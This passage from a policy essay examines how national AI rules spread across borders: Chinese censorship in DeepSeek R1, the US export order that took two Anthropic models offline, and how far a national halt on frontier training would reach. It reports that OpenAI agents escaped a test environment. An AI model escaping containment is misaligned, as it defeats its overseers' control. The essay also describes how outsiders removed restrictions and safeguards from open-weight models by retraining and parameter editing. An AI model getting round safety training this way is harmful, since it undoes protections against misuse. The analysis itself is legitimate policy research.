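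Publishing an unrestricted version may also be politically risky, which would explain why a developer might avoid it even if it took no extra engineering work. A company can't stop people in China from downloading an openly published model. The Measures might not apply to the company for publishing it, but the regulator that approves its Chinese services would know who had made it. No company has confirmed this motive.

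### How outsiders removed the restrictions

In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1-1776. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Retraining took far less work than training R1 from scratch. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to the new model and found none of R1's refusals or stock answers. The new model scored about the same as R1 on tests of reasoning.

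R1-1776's answers were not always better, however. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer nearly all the questions, and used two OpenAI models to judge which version was more accurate. The judges chose the original's answers in 58% and 62.5% of the comparisons. R1-1776, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Retraining removed the censorship but apparently either introduced errors or failed to bring out all the information in R1.

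R1 had learned a good deal about the topics it censored. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, and on nearly all of them the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms. An outsider doesn't have to teach much to a model that has learned the facts and was only trained not to state them.

Other groups edit the parameters directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 from which researchers removed the parameters most associated with censorship, while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Frank had less success than the summary of Frank's paper suggests. The summary reports accurate answers from three of four edited models, but one of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and the share of accurate answers across the three rose only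 from 47% to 53%. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% of its answers were accurate.

A company can therefore undo the restrictions for a small fraction of what the model cost to make, but it has to check the result. Most people won't try, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware. They usually use whichever version an app or cloud company offers, and these companies have little reason to change it unless their customers complain.

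Safety rules have the same weakness. In its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, NIST notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist manipulation through prompts. So they could also undo training that a government had required, such as training to stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

### Products made for China only

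Foreign companies usually apply Chinese requirements only in China. Samsung used Baidu's Ernie model for AI features on Galaxy phones sold there and relied partly on Google's models elsewhere. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China.

Using a partner's model for the Chinese version of an assistant makes an early fork cheap. The two versions use models trained differently and on different data, but the foreign company doesn't pay to train the Chinese one, and the partner has already dealt with the regulator. Using the Chinese model worldwide would save little and could lose the company customers, so *L* is much larger than *D*.

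China's content rules may restrict a foreign company's own product, Microsoft's Copilot. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) says that Copilot faces Chinese restrictions when it operates in China. It cites a user who reported on social media that Copilot would not discuss how to remove Xi Jinping from office but would discuss removing Donald Trump. This single exchange is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether Microsoft changed the model or only added a filter.

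Chinese companies can also offer different products at home and abroad. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok abroad. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it controls both services, so it can set different rules for each.

These cases mostly fit what Siegmann and Anderljung expected in 2022. They doubted foreign companies would spread China's rules but thought Chinese companies' exports could. At the time, the largest Chinese technology companies did little business abroad. By September 2025, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST.

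Chinese models used abroad carry China's restrictions to people whose governments don't require them, but they don't make foreign developers follow the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to copy DeepSeek in training their models on the Chinese Communist Party's view of Taiwan. A business in Brazil can also switch to an American model or use a Chinese one that has been retrained to remove the restrictions.

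## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

A business in Brazil that switches from a Chinese model to an American one then depends on decisions made in Washington. In June 2026 the US government used its export rules to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans in time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

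### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems. These organisations were part of Project Glasswing, a programme that had already given institutions in about 15 countries access to Mythos.

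Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

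These rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for all customers that evening because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

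On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the order's controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed access for foreign partners with the government.

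### Whether the danger justified the order

The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. It acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave. He said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

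Anthropic answered that the problem was narrow and that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do everything the report described. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Some officials who took part in the decision later thought the report had been misleading, according to a New York Times article cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*.

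The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the problem was, although much of it comes from Anthropic itself and Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. If other models could do the same, removing Fable 5 would hardly have hindered an attacker. Critics also suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Semafor also reported concern in Washington that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China.

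Anthropic changed Fable 5 anyway. It added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests from programmers more often. The filter applies to users everywhere, because an attacker could easily get around one that worked only in the United States. It stayed in place after the order ended, so a programmer in Brazil now encounters it because of the US government's concern.

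### How export rules reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. Its main rules, the Export Administration Regulations, get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Under these regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. For example, if a chipmaker shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India.

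Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the one to Anthropic, which covered every foreigner in the world.

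The legal provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used this provision against people from every country, and notes that the letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual basis. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether their developers would receive similar orders (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

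Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used export law because nothing else would work as quickly. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No American agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall a dangerous medicine. Export law was ready to use, but it applies to foreigners. In the 1990s, the government likewise used it to restrict exports of strong encryption, which Americans could use freely at home.

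On this reading, the order singled out foreigners only because the legal tool did. The government had first requested a voluntary withdrawal, which supports Christakis because it would have affected Americans too. But when the government began to relax the order, it approved only organisations based in the United States, so by then, at least, it seems to have cared where the users were based.

### Whether using a model is an export

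People who use Fable 5 send it questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Lawyers disagree about whether anything has been exported, and the answer depends on what Commerce is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling the model's parameters, the dangerous answers it might give, and any use of the running model.

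| What the government controls | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the parameters | foreign employees who work with them directly | ordinary users never receive them |
| dangerous answers | foreign users who ask for them | a total ban makes sense only if the filters fail |
| any use of the model | all foreign users | export rules have usually not covered online services |

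The parameters fit the rules best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But a control on the parameters alone would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers, and it could have kept away some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The argument that a model's answers can be exports relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Those items can include software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build such software might count as an export. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't mention particular kinds of answer.

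Anthropic described the order as covering all use by foreigners, which is the hardest version to defend. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users never see its parameters or code.

Commerce's best reply would probably be that access can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out from it how the program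 was written.

The House of Representatives has also acted as if existing law had a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If the bill became law, the government would have a much stronger case for a similar order.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It had only 90 minutes to act and faced possible criminal penalties, so it could hardly wait for a court to decide whether the order was lawful. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so judges had little time to rule while it still mattered to users.

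### Why an order about foreigners also stopped Americans

Read literally, the letter required a licence for all users except citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. Blocking access by location would therefore have solved only part of Anthropic's problem. The company could have blocked foreign internet addresses within hours, but a Canadian in Chicago would still have had access. It would also have had to keep the models away from foreign employees, and Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

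In the earlier cost comparison, *L* was the American business that Anthropic lost by switching the models off in the US too. *L* was large, but *D*, the cost of serving only the permitted users, was prohibitive in the time available. Heavy penalties for mistakes made it more expensive to separate permitted users from the rest, as Siegmann and Anderljung had expected, and in this case a mistake could also be a crime.

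The order named foreigners, so their loss of access shows its legal reach and is not evidence of a California effect. Americans lost access too, because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners.

Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few organisations connected if it had known who worked there, though probably not within 90 minutes.

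The partial return on 26 June made sorting users much easier. The government listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic then needed to know only a user's organisation, which it could check through the customer's account.

### Power over the company

The order bound Anthropic because it is an American company, regardless of the size of the American market. Anthropic would have had to obey even if only 1% of its customers had been American, and it could not have escaped the order by giving up its American sales. Apple, by contrast, could avoid the EU's conditions by withholding Siri AI there. A country with many users but no frontier developer can block a model at home, but it can't take one offline worldwide.

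A government can use this kind of power only on companies it controls, and in June the US government used it on just one of them. OpenAI and Google kept selling their models, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Moonshot and Zhipu, based in China, had no reason to respond.

The order was narrow in other ways too. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. The order controlled who could use two finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic to train new ones, so it is little evidence of how a ban on training would work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions imposed around the time of release don't slow the development of frontier models. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would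 essentially stop new releases, but the government didn't apply it that widely.

### Whether identity checks would allow a split next time

Anthropic has begun asking some users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks apply to "a few use cases". Users photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a selfie. A company called Persona collects and stores the images.

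Bringing back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was probably not Anthropic's original reason for the checks, although Techzine suggested it might be a motive. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic announced its work with Persona in April and updated its privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order. The policy took effect on 8 July, when Fable 5 was already back.

The checks might still help if the government issued a similar order, but they don't establish whether a user is foreign under its terms. An American driving licence isn't enough, because many foreigners who live in the United States have one. The order would not treat permanent residents as foreign, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is one. Anthropic would need to accept fewer kinds of document and ask for proof of residence status.

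The new policy leaves a larger gap for business customers because it covers only consumer accounts. It excludes company subscriptions and the API developers use to build Claude into their products. A hospital may have thousands of employees behind one contract, and an app built on Claude may have millions of users whom Anthropic never deals with. These businesses would have to check their users' nationality themselves, and some would probably refuse because of discrimination or privacy law.

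With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably offer a model to individual Americans who had proved their status and to a list of approved organisations. With 90 minutes' notice, it would probably have to switch the model off for most people again. It would also still have to keep its foreign staff away from the model, which customer checks cannot do. If a future order used location alone, Anthropic could comply almost immediately and Americans in the US would notice nothing. The criterion the government chooses therefore matters at least as much as the company's identity checks.

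### Reactions in Europe

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off technology Europe relied on. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) includes several of their reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

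Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Christakis thinks the "kill switch" label is wrong because Americans lost access to the models too, but criticises the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. The order cut off a French engineer protecting a hospital's network but didn't apply to an American criminal.

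Some European researchers wanted large joint investments in Europe's own models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. France's Mistral was the obvious company to support, but its models lagged behind the American ones.

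It is too early to say that the order changed European policy. The Commission had already published a package of proposals on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, including a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The order gave supporters of that plan a good example to cite. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would leave it just as exposed to a decision in Washington.

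### Chinese developers

Chinese developers saw an opportunity in the order. Within days, Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and told the public that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong that Monday, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to the new model as well as to Anthropic's trouble.

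An open-weight model protects against this kind of order, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also much cheaper, at $3.48 per million tokens (short pieces of text) written, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But DeepSeek itself estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, and a business that switches may also end up with the Chinese content restrictions.

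There is little evidence that many customers switched because of the order. In Gordon's figures, Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But the order arrived on the Friday evening of the week those figures cover, so Chinese models were already popular there before foreigners lost Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so any customers Chinese developers gained from the order would mainly be in other countries.

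### GPT-5.6 and the pre-release framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licences.

Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, while CAISI continued testing it. The company released the model to the public on 9 July.

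The White House denied giving permission. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This may be legally right, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market after that company resisted a request. OpenAI also said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

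Based on that statement, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.6 more widely in June if the government hadn't intervened, so users in Brazil and Germany waited about two weeks because of a request from Washington. OpenAI didn't need to sort users by nationality, because almost nobody had access during the wait, even in the United States.

When its models returned, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to report serious ways around its safeguards. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

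The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The events of June support this view for the large American developers, which now know what can happen if they refuse. But without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or what the government may ask for.

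Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't constrain Chinese developers, because it leaves out open models and relies on companies to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An American developer may therefore hold back a new model for up to 30 days while a Chinese competitor publishes one that anyone, including Americans, can download.

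## How far a national halt on frontier AI would reach

A national halt would go much further than the US framework's delay of up to 30 days, because developers could not even train a model above the limit during the halt. No government had ordered a halt by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where a few rules about how companies make things changed production abroad.

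### Three ways to write the order

A government could forbid anyone from training models above the limit inside the country (a *territorial ban*). It could forbid its own companies from doing so anywhere, including in data centres they rent abroad (a *company order*). Or it could forbid the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place (a *market ban*). It could also combine these measures.

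| | Who has to stop training | Easiest way around it | Effect on foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial ban | anyone who trains in the country | train in a foreign data centre | none, unless they train there |
| Company order | companies based in the country | move the company abroad | none |
| Market ban | nobody | sell a smaller model there, or leave | lost sales |

A territorial ban or company order would have to cover work inside the laboratory, most of which the EU's AI Act exempts.

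The territorial ban is the easiest to escape. Suppose a developer based in the halting country earns 100 there and 300 elsewhere, as in the earlier example. If it stops training new models, customers gradually leave for better ones, and it loses two-thirds of its profit, or about 267. The company would gain by moving its training abroad if the move cost less than that. It could still sell the new models at home, because the ban doesn't cover sales. Large developers already use data centres in several countries, and the main difficulty might be finding enough chips.

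An order directed at a company closes this route. The company can't escape the order by giving up customers at home either, because it applies wherever the company sells, as the June 2026 order did to Anthropic. The company has to stop or find a way to leave the country's jurisdiction altogether. But foreign developers can ignore the order, and they may pick up some of its customers.

### A foreign developer's choice

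Only a market ban gives foreign developers a reason to change. Suppose the company in the example is foreign, and the country where it earns 100 of its 400 imposes a market ban. Complying there costs 20 (*C*). The profit it would lose elsewhere by staying below the limit (*L*) is much larger than in the earlier examples, because it would give up the progress its competitors make. Suppose *L* is 200, and keeping a separate line of smaller models for the halting country (*D*) costs 100.

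If the company stays below the limit everywhere, it earns 100 − 20 + 300 − 200 = 180. If it runs two lines of models, it earns 100 − 20 + 300 − 100 = 280. If it leaves the country, it earns 300, so it leaves and continues training.

A larger market would change the result. In the next table, total profit stays at 400, *C* and *D* don't change, and *L* is always two-thirds of what the company earns outside the halting country.

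| Profit from the halting country | Below the limit everywhere | Two lines of models | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 180 | 280 | 300 | leave |
| 40% | 220 | 280 | 240 | two lines |
| 70% | 300 | 280 | 120 | below the limit everywhere |

The company stays in the market if the country provides more than 30% of its profit. It gives up large models everywhere only if that share exceeds 62.5%. Few developers are likely to earn that large a share of their profit in a single foreign country.

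A *D* of 100 may also be too high. Developers already sell older and smaller models alongside their best ones, so a compliant line might cost little extra. If *D* were 20, the company would earn 360 by keeping two lines, even with only a quarter of its profit at stake. People in the halting country would get weaker models, and the company would go on training stronger ones for everyone else.

The government could prevent this by banning all products from any company that trains above the limit anywhere. The company would then have to stop such training or leave the country. It would stop if the country provided more than 43% of its profit, which is still a large share but well below 62.5%.

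*L* also depends on what competitors do. If the strongest ones have already stopped, a developer that stops too loses fewer customers. With *L* at 60 instead of 200, the company in the first row would earn 320 by staying below the limit everywhere, more than it would earn by leaving. A market ban would therefore work better alongside a company order that had already stopped most of the leading developers. The opposite could also happen, because a developer that keeps going after its competitors have stopped might win most of the world market. A company that had hoped only to keep up would then have a reason to try to lead.

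Enforcing a market ban would also be difficult. A regulator can't tell from a model's answers how much computation went into training it, so it would need records from the developer or the data centre. It would also have to decide how to treat a small model trained on the answers of a large, banned one, since the small model might be below the limit but still get much of its ability from the large one.

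### Moving out of reach

Pollution rules cost most companies too little to show whether a company order would drive developers abroad. Vogel and Kagan describe more useful work by Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who asked when companies that can move are most likely to weaken national rules. They listed four circumstances, which rarely occur together: the products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, conditions differ greatly between countries, companies have little money tied up in existing sites, and moving and trading cost little.

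A national halt would create the largest possible difference between countries, because a company could do its main work in one but not the other. The other factors affecting whether a company would move are less clear. A company that rents computing power has fewer assets tied to one place than one that owns its data centres. Either would still need its researchers to agree to move and a host country with enough chips and electricity.

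The government could also stop the company from taking its models along. As Rozenshtein notes, the Biden administration briefly put model parameters under export control, though President Trump withdrew the rule. It could restrict its citizens too. In October 2022 the United States limited the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China, and some Chinese companies told their American engineers to stop work within days. Foreign researchers could still leave with what they knew, so controls would slow a move more than prevent it. After a halt in the United States, though, few other places could match what they left behind.

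### Whether production rules spread

Vogel's *Trading Up* dealt mainly with rules on traded products. Later researchers tested whether rules on production spread the same way, with mixed results.

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at the cost of reducing pollution in each American state between 1977 and 1994. If other states had followed California on environmental policy generally, and not just on cars, their costs should have moved with California's. The study found "at best a minor role for California".

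Rocha and Thakur made the broadest comparison in *Economic Integration and Diffusion of Regulatory Standards*. They followed 19 types of technical rule in 92 countries from 1995 to 2019 and found that countries tended to adopt the rules of the places they exported to. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of exports subject to a rule raised the chance of adopting it at home by about 6–12% of the average rate with one method and by 26–34% with another.

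Rules on a product's physical features spread more strongly than rules on how it is made, and rules on finished goods spread more strongly than rules on parts. Rocha and Thakur think this is because officials can check compliance more easily. For packaged insulin medicines, a fifth of the countries had labelling rules by 1994, while fewer than a tenth had adopted some of the process rules by 2019.

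Even the process rules in this study were conditions that imports had to meet, so they resemble a market ban. The study doesn't show what happens when a country restricts only its own producers.

The best evidence for the spread of production rules concerns workers' rights. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries whose exports went to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws. In a summary quoted by The American Prospect (2011), Mosley said that both laws and practices tended to improve. The original article found a weaker effect on practices, so in some countries the laws may have improved more than the treatment of workers.

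Buyers can also reward better production directly. *Does Compliance Pay?* (2019) used data on more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that those meeting retailers' social standards gained about 4% in annual orders. That might pay for fire exits or proper overtime records, but a frontier developer would need a far larger reward to give up its next model.

### Cosmetics tested on animals

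The EU's rules on animal testing for cosmetics combined a territorial ban with a market ban. The EU banned animal testing of finished cosmetics within its territory in 2004 and of ingredients in 2009. Companies could still have tested elsewhere, so it also banned the sale of cosmetics if the company had tested them or their ingredients on animals anywhere to meet EU rules. The sales ban covered most kinds of test from 2009 and the rest from March 2013.

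The rules changed how companies worked outside Europe. A company that wanted to launch one face cream worldwide had good reason to prove its safety without animals, and large manufacturers invested in alternatives such as laboratory-grown skin. Other governments also acted, including India, which banned animal testing for cosmetics and the import of tested products in 2014. Campaigners in many countries wanted such laws anyway, so the EU's rules were not the only cause.

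China was the main exception. For years it required animal tests on imported cosmetics, and many Western brands accepted this to sell there. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that a company may not rely on results from such tests to show that a product is safe for Europe. A brand could therefore allow the tests in China, use other evidence in Europe and sell the same cream in both. China dropped the requirement for many ordinary products in 2021, on certain conditions.

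Like a limit on training, this rule concerns something a customer can't see in the product. The EU could enforce it because manufacturers already had to keep a safety file for each cosmetic, including records of any animal tests. An AI regulator would need similar files on how developers trained their models.

The main difference is what companies had to give up. Cosmetics manufacturers could continue to sell and improve their products, and many ingredients already had enough safety data, so *L* was modest. A halt would take away the improved product itself and allow no other method of making it.

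### Monsanto's wheat

In May 2004 the American seed company Monsanto stopped its breeding and field research on a wheat it had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. It had applied for approval in the United States and Canada, but farmers could not yet buy the seed. Monsanto said the wheat had become less attractive than its other projects, partly because farmers were planting less spring wheat.

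Foreign buyers were the larger obstacle. American farmers exported about half their wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe had warned that they might stop buying any North American wheat if farmers there grew the modified kind. The EU had not approved the modified wheat, so importers could not legally have sold it there. Many American and Canadian farmers opposed the launch because they feared losing these customers.

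The threat worked because modified wheat is hard to keep separate from ordinary wheat. Farmers share machinery, silos and trains, so a little modified grain could end up in an ordinary shipment. *D* was very high, and much of the loss would have fallen on farmers who never planted Monsanto's seed. By contrast, Monsanto sold modified soya and maize widely despite European resistance. Much of that harvest went into animal feed, and the EU had approved some varieties.

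In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant genetically modified wheat on the condition that Brazil, its largest wheat customer, agreed to import it. Brazil approved flour made from the wheat in 2021, and Argentina allowed sales to go ahead in 2022.

Monsanto's decision looks more like a halt than the cosmetics case does, because the company gave up a product everywhere, including in countries that might have allowed it. But AI models, unlike crops, don't mix in transit, so a developer can run one model for Japan and another for the United States. Monsanto could also turn to its other crops, whereas a frontier developer would give up its main product.

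A market ban on an AI model could reach further if it also covered goods made with the model's help. A car company would then have to know which model had written the code in each part, and its suppliers would have to know the same about their own parts. Many of these companies might find it easier to avoid banned models altogether.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose trade rules of roughly this kind. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Members could then refuse goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and stop exporting advanced chips to such countries.

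The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies assess countries in similar ways. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to reveal the developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

Trager and colleagues were writing about licensing, not a halt. In their example, developers would need a licence to develop or release models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But members could also agree on a training limit that no developer may exceed, and enforce it with the same trade rules.

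This would change the cost comparison for both companies and governments. A country's certificate would depend on what all the companies there did, so a company could no longer keep its market by offering a smaller model. The government would have to weigh the loss of many industries' exports, not just one AI company's sales. A country that earns little from selling AI abroad may still earn a great deal from exporting cars and electronics designed with it.

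The United States has used a similar method to protect sea turtles. Under a 1989 law, it bars shrimp from countries unless it certifies that their fishing fleets protect turtles about as well as its own. Several exporting countries required their boats to fit escape hatches for turtles. The World Trade Organization ruled in 1998 that the United States was applying the law unfairly, but accepted a more flexible version in 2001. Trade law therefore leaves some room for import bans based on how foreign producers make a product.

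Shrimp are easy to do without, but a ban on everything made with Chinese AI could cover a large part of China's exports and would be very expensive for the country imposing it. Governments might be tempted not to enforce it. Trager and colleagues suggest that members should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates, so that enforcement would be the default and avoiding it would take political effort. They concede that this could break down if one of the largest markets left.

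A single country could start such a scheme but could hardly make it work alone. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group and adding members later. The group would need enough buying power to make exclusion costly, which probably means including at least two of the United States, the EU and China.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

A court could also order a halt. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

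Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices. It quotes warnings from leaders of the companies being sued and lists recent incidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, among them developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The nonprofits that filed it also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the community.

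If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, a state court would issue an order against the five companies, four of which have their headquarters in California. The order would bind the companies themselves, so in principle it could also cover training in Texas or abroad. The companies would probably argue that California's unfair competition law does not normally apply outside the state, as the state's highest court held in a 2011 case against Oracle. The nonprofits could answer that managers in California decide what to train. An order limited to data centres in California would leave the companies free to train elsewhere.

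The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits will find it harder to persuade a judge to ban a whole line of research over harm that has mostly not happened yet. The incidents so far might justify a narrower order, such as one on how the companies contain their models during tests. No court had ruled by mid-November.

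Similar cases are under way elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its spokesman asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". A company that stops alone has good reason to want this, because it loses fewer customers if its competitors stop too.

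Even a San Francisco ruling that granted everything the plaintiffs want would not apply to Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral or any Chinese developer, because none of them is a defendant.

### Who would carry on

The reach of a halt depends heavily on which jurisdiction orders it. A company order from the United States would stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, along with Meta and SpaceX. The same order from the EU would mainly affect Mistral. Because the EU has a large market but few frontier developers, it would have to rely on a market ban. Most foreign companies would probably respond by offering smaller models there.

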